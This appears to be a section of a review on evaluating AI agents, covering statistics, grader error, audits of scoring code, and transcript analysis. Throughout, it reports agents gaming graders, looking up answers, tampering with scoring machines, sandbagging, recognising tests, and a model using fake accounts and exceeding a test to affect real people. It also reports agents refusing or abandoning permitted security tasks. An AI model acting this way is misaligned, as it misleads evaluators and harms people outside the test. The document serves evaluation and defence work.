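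Most agent benchmarks fall short of these numbers. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks can reliably detect a gap of about 6 points between agents scoring near 60%. With Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, the gap has to be about 15 points. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks for a new agent, but even 50 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 runs are enough to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures concern the benchmark's own 500 tasks, so they don't show that the improvement would carry over to other bugs. Doing 36 runs also takes a lot of computation, since it means 18,000 trials of each agent.

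A team evaluating agents on one particular job needs to run that job many times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the results were scored on a million flights the agents never saw. Six combinations of agent and model were run 52 times each. A single combination's results typically varied more between runs than the six averages differed from one another. Comparing two combinations on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and distinguishing the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

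Three runs still helped produce a better program. The best of three attempts that obeyed the task's data rules reliably outperformed a single attempt on the unseen flights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could pick the best one because they had labelled flights to test it on. A developer who wants one good result may therefore need only a few attempts, but would need many more to decide which agent to buy.

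Software can handle most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements decades-old statistical methods for paired and clustered comparisons in language-model evaluations.

### Correcting for grader error

More trials can't correct a grader that errs consistently. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $s$ the share of successful trials that the grader passes, and $t$ the share of failed trials that it fails. The observed pass rate is then, on average,

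$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-t).$$

The first term counts the successes that the grader recognised, and the second counts its false passes. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected grader tends to overrate weak agents and underrate strong ones. For example, a grader that passes 90% of successes and fails 70% of failures overrates any agent whose true success rate is below 75%. It also multiplies the true gap between two agents by $s + t - 1$, where $s$ is the share of successes it passes and $t$ is the share of failures it fails, so agents 10 points apart would appear only 6 points apart.

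If the grader's error rates are the same for both agents, the better one should still come out ahead on average. The ranking can reverse when the error rates differ:

| | True success rate | Successes passed ($s$) | Failures failed ($t$) | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 90% | 95% | 56% |
| Agent B | 55% | 90% | 80% | 58.5% |

Agent B might gain its false passes by describing unfinished work more convincingly. Correcting each agent's score with its own error rates recovers 60% for A and 55% for B. Using A's error rates for both would make the comparison worse, because B's corrected score would be 63% and its apparent lead would grow from 2.5 points to 2.9.

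*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two models that answered biology questions. The better model was ahead by 4.8 points, but the grader's scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind. With separate corrections, the 95% interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because the grader barely distinguished the better model's right answers from its wrong ones. For that model, $s + t - 1$ was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the estimates.

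A better grader needs many human labels too. Suppose experts label 100 successes and 100 failures from each agent in the table, or 400 trials in all. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected gap a standard error of about 4.2 points from the uncertainty in $s$ and $t$ alone, even if the agents run an unlimited number of trials. The true gap is 5 points, so the corrected scores would probably rank the agents correctly but couldn't establish which was better. Fiedler recommends confidence intervals that include this uncertainty, as do Lee and colleagues. When the intervals are too wide to be useful, improving the grader is likely to help more than running more trials.

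### Trials without an ordinary result

Some trials end in a timeout, a crash or a refusal, and some never start. Suppose that of 100 planned trials, 48 pass, 32 fail, 9 time out, 5 crash, 4 end in a refusal and 2 never start. The score is 48% if the harness counts everything except a pass as a failure, 52% if it leaves out the crashes and the trials that never started, and 60% if it leaves out all 20 trials that neither passed nor failed.

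A timeout should normally count as a failure when the time limit is part of the test. Excluding timeouts from the score would favour slow agents, because their unfinished trials are often on the hardest tasks. If the limit was shorter than intended, the evaluator has to rerun the affected trials.

How to score a crashed trial depends on what caused the crash, as the experiments with memory limits showed. Many harnesses could avoid the question by restarting a crashed trial until it finishes, but on average this gives the same score as leaving crashes out. If an agent succeeds in 48% of trials, fails in 32% and crashes the computer in the other 20%, restarts would raise its score from 48% to 60%. A harness could prevent this by limiting restarts and not allowing them when the agent caused the crash.

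Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that refuses a customer's legitimate request has failed to do the job. But when a safety team is measuring whether a model *can* carry out an attack, a refusal is closer to missing data, because it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Counting it as an ordinary failure could make a dangerous model look harmless. On some τ-bench tasks, refusing is the correct answer.

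Trials that never start can also bias a score. If the budget runs out before the longest tasks begin, the tasks that did run are probably easier than the full set. The evaluator can show how far the score could shift by counting all the missing trials as failures, then counting them all as passes. In the example, doing this for the crashed trials and those that never started gives a range of 48% to 55%. This range reflects only the uncertainty from missing data, and the standard error is additional.

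### Rollout Cards and the choice of reporting rule

Readers can check these choices only if the evaluator publishes them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited the code of 50 popular repositories for testing and training agents and models. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Of the repositories, 31 dropped failures without counting them anywhere visible, 11 silently included them in the score, and 9 recorded them somewhere else. These counts add up to 51 because one repository handled failures in two ways. The audit covered the software's behaviour, so a researcher using one of these tools could still have reported the numbers in a paper.

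On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o depended partly on how missing patches were scored. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures, and leaving them out reduced its lead to 13.3 points.

Other rules had larger effects. Masters and colleagues graded stored τ-bench trials both by the final database and by the tool calls the agent had made. The choice moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, the same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when they had to beat the median human competitor and 13.3% when they had to win a gold medal. These two rules measure different levels of achievement, but a reader who saw only "pass rate" could easily compare one with the other. Alternative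 rules had much less effect on simpler tests, changing scores by 0.6 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and by 1.0 point on GPQA, a set of science questions.

A *rollout* is the record of one trial, and a rollout card is a package that Masters and colleagues want researchers to publish with each score. It contains:

- the task, the environment, the agent's actions and the files it produced, with timings and any failures
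- every rule used to turn the records into a score, with its code or version
- a "drops manifest" that lists which trials and which parts of the records each score left out, and why

With such a package, another researcher can count crashes differently, calculate pass^k or apply a new grader without paying for the trials again.

Researchers can reuse the records to answer new questions. Masters and colleagues re-examined GAP, a published safety test, and selected 4,855 responses whose text its graders had judged safe. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had still made a forbidden tool call, usually while telling the user that it wouldn't help, so a score based only on the text would have missed these calls.

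Masters and colleagues released software that produces the cards, along with 21 examples. They acknowledge that privacy or licensing rules may force a researcher to remove parts of a record, and that a developer can still emphasise whichever score looks best. But if the records are complete, others can calculate the less flattering scores themselves.

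## Agents that exploit the grader or recognise the test

The scoring methods described so far assume that an agent passes by doing the task. An agent that finds a workaround also passes, and running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of how often the workaround succeeds.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example that computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at a conference that year. A coding agent made a key-value store (a simple database that saves values and returns them on request) about six times faster. The new version passed the tests, but it no longer stored any data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each requested value instead of looking it up.

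The people who set up the test had left two gaps. They never required the database to store whatever users gave it, and their test data were more predictable than real data. Lorica points out that fixing one gap wouldn't necessarily fix the other. Random test values would have caught this program, but not one that gains speed by keeping everything in memory and loses it all when the computer restarts. Someone would still have to require that data survive a restart, and test for it.

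### Four threats to a score

The database agent *satisfied the check without doing the task*. It left the tests unchanged and returned the values they required. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), an article from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some crashed the server with a generic attack, and the grader accepted the crash.

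In *answer lookup*, the agent finds the solution during the trial, for example in a published walkthrough of a security challenge or in a later version of the software it must repair. Some models had already seen SWE-bench Verified's answers in training, but a lookup happens during the trial, so it leaves a trace in the transcript and the evaluator can try to block it. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Scale AI found that blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

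An agent can also *change the scoring process* by editing the tests, altering the code that calculates the score or getting into the machine that does the grading. During the development of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on repairing computer systems, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grader's machine. An agent with such access might be able to give itself any score.

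The fourth threat is *test recognition*, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness. The agent behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use because the situation looks like a test. This can happen even when the agent does the task honestly and the grader judges it correctly.

### How often agents exploit the grader

Published cheating rates range from 0% to 73%, partly because evaluators count different things. CAISI searched its stored transcripts for trials that passed because of cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts attempts in cybersecurity tests, whether or not they worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested made such attempts, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives the rates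 for two of them. *OWE-Bench* also counts attempts.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,810 passing trials and looked for passes the agent hadn't earned. They also quote METR's 2025 results for OpenAI's o3 on two task sets, RE-Bench and HCAST.

| Source | Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | o3 on RE-Bench | Trials with an exploit | 30.4% |
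| METR, 2025 | o3 on HCAST | Trials with an exploit | 0.7% |
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Trials passed by cheating | 0.1% by lookup, 0.2% by gaming the grader |
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Trials passed by cheating | 0.3% |
| Hamin and Edelman | CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | Trials passed by cheating | 4.8% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 on cyber tasks | Trials with an attempt | 14.1% |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview on cyber tasks | Trials with an attempt | 7.8% |
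| *OWE-Bench* | 14 models on engineering tasks | Trials with an attempt | 38 of 2,912 (1.3%) |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed exploit | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed exploit | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed exploit | 71 of 104 (68%) |
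| Luo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed exploit | 0 of 96 |

The rate of exploits depends on the task as much as on the model. METR's two figures are for the same model, and one possible reason for the gap is that agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol had a confirmed exploit on 68% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro but only 13% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Many of the SWE-bench Pro exploits used a git history that still contained the reference solution.

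The 73% for Fable 5 is the share of tasks counted as exploited, not the share of trials in which it cheated. Luo and colleagues left out failed trials and compared only tasks that every model in the comparison had passed. They counted a task as exploited if any of its passing trials was, so a model with more trials per task had more chances to have a task counted.

Failed tasks drop out of the comparison, but this explains little of the fall in exploit rates from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, and Fable 5.1 did pass 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had exploits on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. Better training is a plausible cause of the newest models' low rates but not an established one, because Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same network access or scaffold.

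Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit tests more. NIST describes an experiment with benchmarks altered so that agents could pass only by cheating, in which more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

People can also disagree about what counts as an exploit. Two researchers on Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing trials as earned or unearned. They agreed on 34, but kappa was only 0.25, and one researcher was consistently stricter. The team's automated judges matched every verdict on which the two researchers fully agreed, but those were probably the clearest cases.

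### What each defence costs

The most direct protection against tampering is to grade the work where the agent can't reach the grader. OWE-Bench copies the agent's work into a clean version of the project and runs its own checking code there. One model tried to hide forbidden changes by editing the program that collected them, but no tampering raised a score. This kind of protection makes a harness more complex and slower to run. gentic.news' *AI Agents Caught Cheating* (2026) reports that defences on one benchmark of machine-learning agents added 25–31% to the running time.

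Even a separate grader has to open the agent's output. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a recurring fault in which the grader loads a file format that can contain runnable code, so the agent's code runs during grading. Accepting only plain data avoids this but rules out some kinds of task. *BenchShield* also found that exploits usually began midway through a trial, after some legitimate work, so inspecting the environment at the start and the answer at the end isn't enough. Separating the grader would not have helped with the key-value store, because that agent did not interact with the grader.

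Private tasks make answers harder to look up, but outsiders can't check the tasks, as with FrontierCode's disputed error rate. Each trial of a hosted model also sends the task to the company that runs the model, so the evaluator needs either an agreement that the company won't keep the task or a supply of new tasks. An easier option is to publish the task and hide only the test data. One agent in OWE-Bench tried and failed to guess the secret numbers that the harness used to generate its data.

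Restricting the network stops online lookups but can also block useful documentation. It can't be used in tests of web research, and it doesn't hide answers already in the task's files. But it helps protect people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's cyber tests no longer have open internet access by default.

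Hidden tests that changed each round would have stopped the database agent, because it could not have predicted the values. But the evaluator has to work out the right answer for every version. Some versions will also be harder than others, so agents being compared should get the same ones. With hidden tests, evaluators may also be tempted to check for things the instruction never mentioned.

Evaluators can look for exploits before they release a benchmark. Luo and colleagues cite a project in which one agent attacked graders, a second repaired them and a third confirmed that honest solutions still passed. An attacker given only the task description successfully exploited 16% of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks. On KernelBench, repairs cut the attacks' success rate from 62% to 0%.

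That 0% covers only the attacks the project tried, and a stronger agent may find others. One of Luo and colleagues' own patches blocked the recorded exploit, but an agent could still reach the same protected information by another route. They now run new trials after each repair and audit the passes again, which takes more work than replaying the old exploit.

Clear rules are the easiest defence, and Hamin and Edelman recommend putting them in the prompt. They also want each benchmark to standardise what agents may use, so that evaluators agree on whether, for example, a web search counts as cheating. Rules make violations easier to judge but don't reliably prevent them. Models broke explicit rules in AISI's tests, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Lorica therefore prefers taking away an agent's login details to telling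 it not to use them. A long list of prohibitions could also make a task look more like a test.

### When the agent recognises the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers the institute's tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of trials that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has an opportunity to deceive someone. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also reports the 96% figure.

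A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audit of the same model came closer to measuring whether it acted on the possibility. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators examined the model's internal activity and found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

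Test recognition matters less for conclusions about ability than for conclusions about behaviour. An agent that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. But a conclusion about behaviour is a prediction of what the agent will do elsewhere, where it may not think it is being tested and so may act differently.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of trials when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, the evaluator will measure

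$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 10\% \approx 1.4\%.$$

In ordinary use, where the agent doesn't suspect a test, the rate would be 10%. More trials of the same kind would only confirm the 1.4%. The evaluator could look only at trials where the agent suspected nothing, but there would be about 20 of those in 500, and even a clean record in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

The size of the effect in real models is still uncertain. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more and got higher safety scores. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a crude, artificial request for something harmful is easy to recognise as a test and easy to refuse. The paper also cites stronger evidence from experiments in which altering a model's internal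 awareness of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

Other experiments edit the model's written reasoning to add or remove sentences about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which these edits changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on open-weight models, in which they had little or no effect on the models' answers. An evaluator can't assume either result will hold for a new model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

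In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They re-created the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

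Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test.

Ability scores can also mislead, because an agent can fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and reasoned that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence that an agent lacks them than a high score is that it has them.

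Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but this takes work, and connecting the test to the real internet let Mythos 5 reach real people. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. This requires access to the model's internals, and the altered model isn't quite the one customers will use.

### Whose fault a shortcut is, and how to score it

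An unexpected solution isn't always an exploit. If the database agent had found that the old program saved every value twice and removed the second save, the test's designers might have been just as surprised, but users would have had a faster database that worked. It helps to ask whether the person who wanted the task done would accept the result after learning how the agent got it.

If an agent passes a trial in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the trial shouldn't count as evidence of the ability being tested, whoever was at fault. CAISI takes this position, and NIST explains that only the evaluator's intention matters for the validity of a measurement. Counting exploits as passes would also penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

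Blame does matter for a separate judgement, whether the agent can be trusted. An agent told only to take a server offline has done nothing wrong by crashing it, even if the evaluator meant it to exploit a particular flaw. Luo and colleagues count a pass as a violation only if the transcript shows a definite way of bypassing the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. Other unearned passes lose their credit but don't count as misconduct.

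Sometimes the evaluator and the agent are both at fault, since a broken task doesn't entitle an agent to attack the evaluator's systems. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that nobody could solve it. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

OWE-Bench scores exploits as zero. Eight of the 38 exploit attempts had earned some reward, and removing it lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Where exploits are common, scoring them as zero can badly understate an agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Luo and colleagues report that Cursor audited 731 trials by Claude Opus 4.8, which matches the number of tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set, and found that 57% looked up the published fix. Scoring all of those as zero would have left the model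 with at most 43%, well below its score in Cursor's run with restricted access, described earlier.

The better remedy is therefore to repair the task and rerun every agent in the comparison, since the repair may also change the task for agents that never used the shortcut. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can score exploits as zero and publish how many there were, so that readers know how far the score might understate the agent's ability. The evaluator should count failed attempts separately. Incident-Arena distinguishes between suspicious behaviour, such as searching for solution files, real exploits, and exploits that earned a pass. A buyer deciding whether to give an agent access to company systems would want to know about all three, including attempts that never affected a score.

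## Reading the transcripts

A successful exploit looks like any other pass in the scores, so the evaluators who counted exploits had to find them by reading the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that every credible agent evaluation needs this kind of reading, and that it can reveal more than cheating.

### Three inferences from a score

Kirgis and colleagues argue that passes and failures alone don't justify inferring that an agent has the ability being tested, that the ability will be useful in real work, or that the agent is safe to use. They collected cases in which each of these inferences failed. A buyer who sees that an agent passed 80% of a benchmark's tasks is likely to make all three.

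A score can overstate an agent's ability. Some web agents that had to answer questions through online research found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository, noted that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. A score can also be too low. A bug in the scoring of METR's HCAST tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

An agent that is good at finding products may still get stuck on real shopping sites. In one study of web agents, CAPTCHAs and pop-up windows limited the benefit of improving other skills.

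Agents can complete a task without doing it safely. Web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy broke that policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. Scores for failed trials can hide risks too, since an agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the code both get zero.

### From a question to a scan

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for analysing transcripts. Evaluators should decide which inference to test, make sure the record is complete enough to test it, check any automated labels against human labels, and relate the labels to passes and failures. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Kirgis paper, turns much the same approach into a procedure. Its worked example is a quality check on Cybench,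 whose 40 security challenges each require the agent to find a hidden piece of text.

The purpose of an analysis determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can check every hit by hand, so false alarms matter much less than missed cases. Someone estimating how much a behaviour lowers the pass rate has to worry about both. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust their unexpectedly low Cybench results.

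To judge whether an agent broke a rule, a reader needs every error message the agent saw and every instruction it received, including those from the scaffold and the company that runs the model. Researchers discovered late that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety benchmark, showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. For Cybench, Dubois and colleagues recorded the tools, prompts and limits, and removed incomplete trials. Removing those trials is questionable in a quality check, because a trial that stopped early may be evidence of the fault they were looking for.

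It helps to read a random sample of transcripts, as well as trials that look odd, such as passes with very few steps or hard tasks solved by an agent that failed easy ones. In the low-scoring Cybench trials, some agents called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

Once the question had narrowed from trust to refusals, Dubois and colleagues defined four categories for the trials: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and persistent refusal with no attempt.

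A *scan* is an automated search of the transcripts. In this case, a language model assigned each transcript to one of the four categories. It read whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. The team first tried the scan on ten transcripts and found that the scanning model sometimes attempted the security challenge instead of classifying the transcript. They recommend asking the model to cite specific messages, since scanning models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

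**Validate it.** The usual measures are precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the scan flags. *F1* combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The refusal scan had an F1 of 0.998 against human labels. Dubois and colleagues also noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable or the container was broken, so they added these cases to the "indirect refusal" category.

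These results work better as an illustration than as evidence that scans are reliable. One researcher made the labels, and the team checked the revised scan against the same labels that had prompted the revision. The paper also describes 400 trials in one step and 1,247 transcripts in another, and names GPT-5 as the scanning model before giving results for Claude Sonnet 4. The revised category is debatable, because an agent that says the container is broken may be right.

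Kirgis and colleagues recommend first reporting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed trials. If agents take shortcuts almost only in trials they fail, the shortcuts have barely inflated the score. They then recommend calculating a *risk ratio*, the pass rate in trials with the behaviour divided by the pass rate in trials without it. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the passes, since the behaviour may be more common on easy tasks.

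An earlier study, the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, shows how much refusals can matter. It covers 6,390 trials by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its trials, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate would count all of these trials as failures.

### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-bench's airline tasks with 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. τ-bench had passed every task-validity item on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, so there was little reason to expect many faults.

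The researchers started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard, so the opposite pattern suggests a fault in the task. The researchers used these cases to write a rubric, then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, answer key and transcript for failed trials. The models judged whether the agent in each trial had followed the policy and done what the customer asked. If it had, the models looked for an answer key that contradicted the policy or the database, or an instruction with more than one reasonable reading. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

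They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't say which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading code has an error | 8 | The cabin upgrade tool changes only the price |

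In three of the eight tasks with ambiguous instructions, the simulated customer made a mistake. It booked a new flight it wasn't supposed to book, confused the direction of a flight, or cancelled a reservation instead of asking for a certificate. An agent that follows such a customer's requests will still leave the database in the wrong state. The grader can't distinguish this from the agent's own mistake, but a person who reads the conversation can.

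Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5, the chance that all five trials of a task succeed, was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 tasks without faults. The original figure was therefore 48% lower. Some arithmetic shows how little the faulty tasks contributed:

$$\frac{50 \times 20.8\% - 25 \times 40.0\%}{25} = 1.6\%$$

With a pass^5 of 1.6%, the faulty tasks were close to automatic failures.

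However, a repaired benchmark might not give 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks without fixing and rerunning them, and the fixed versions could be harder or easier than the rest. The rubric also covered only failed trials, so the scan missed any false passes, which τ-bench also has, as the do-nothing agent showed.

The count of 25 depends partly on who checks the tasks. A team at Amazon had independently reviewed the same tasks and found faults in 24, including 20 of Kirgis and colleagues' 25. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, a kappa of about 0.64. The models found nearly all the faults but raised more false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers confirmed 23, so an evaluator who dropped all 35 without checking would have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

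The transcripts also showed differences that the pass^5 scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline would much rather have an agent whose failures don't give money away, particularly once customers learn that pressure works.

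### Current tools

Kirgis and colleagues ran their scans in Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also used it to analyse 2,184 transcripts. An analysis in Docent combines two kinds of steps, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*. A query selects or counts records, such as the failed trials of each model. A reading step sends the selected transcripts to a language model with a question, such as what the agent's main mistake was, and a second reading step can group the answers into categories. A coding agent usually writes these steps, and the user can inspect them.

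Such scans can lead directly to repairs. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes using Docent to find that InterCode, a benchmark used to assess cyber risk, lacked software packages that agents were trying to use. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if none exists. It recommends having the model measure the same thing, such as the time spent exploring files, in each transcript separately so that a person can compare the results.

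AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which can scan transcripts from Inspect and several other systems. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can search for fixed phrases or have a language model answer a question about each transcript, and can compare the results with human labels during the scan.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each transcript against a list of known kinds of cheating, with an "other" category for new ones. The models also receive the intended solution, which helps them recognise an unintended one. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases that average at least 5.

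### Whether better tasks would be enough

Transcripts were used to correct τ-bench's answer keys, but many of the faults could be found without running a trial, for example by comparing the key with the policy. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a properly built benchmark wouldn't need transcript analysis, but they argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

In experiments with automated audits, reviewing the tasks alone caught most known faults, and adding full transcripts caught some of the rest. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on a set of scientific programming tasks in which one model found 83.3% of the faults from the tasks alone and 91.7% when it also had full transcripts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested five models on another science benchmark,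 adding only short summaries of the trials. The share of faults found by at least one model rose from 83.3% to 87.5%, but two of the models did worse individually.

In their own scans, Mohl and colleagues found a CORE-Bench task in which the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. The labels were written in the plotting program, so the agent read them there without running any of the programs. A reviewer could have noticed this beforehand only by thinking of the shortcut, whereas the transcript showed the agent taking it.

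### How often scans are wrong

Mohl and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could scan for four kinds of fault. The highest F1 score was 0.74, for GPT-5.4's search for tasks that agents could pass by guessing, and the lowest was 0.14, for Sonnet's search for broken tools. GPT-5.4 found 74% of the real cases of broken tools, but its F1 of 0.27 on that search implies that only about one in six of its flags was correct.

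Many of the scans' false alarms came from a lack of context about the tasks. Agents in CORE-Bench have to install software themselves, so error messages about missing packages are part of the test. The scans also flagged almost every CVE-Bench trial for access to hidden information, although finding such information is the point of the tasks.

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the people who labelled the test transcripts could see the scans' results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a better design, in which two groups of people label 150 failed trials without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. A model with a moderately high F1 may also do little better than a simple rule. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.67 at identifying which speakers in a conversation caused a failure, while a rule that blamed every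 speaker reached 0.63.

Scans can also miss problems that their prompts don't describe. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving the correct fix from a project's git history. The model called this "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report explaining the problem. Their tool, Hodoscope, instead shows a person which actions are unusually common in one group of trials compared with others. With it, they found a similar leak in Commit0, a coding benchmark, after inspecting at most 12 actions. When the maintainers closed the leak, the scores of all five affected models fell. But a comparison between models won't reveal a shortcut that they all use equally often.

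Evaluators can still use an imperfect scan if people label a random sample of the same trials. In simulations for *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), human labels on 12% of the trials reduced the average error in the estimated rate to about 2 percentage points, while reusing thousands of labels from other trials left an error of nearly 8 points.

A clean result is informative only if the sample is large enough. Suppose a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a person notices it 80% of the time. The chance of finding no cases in 75 random transcripts is

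$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.8)^{75} \approx 5\%.$$

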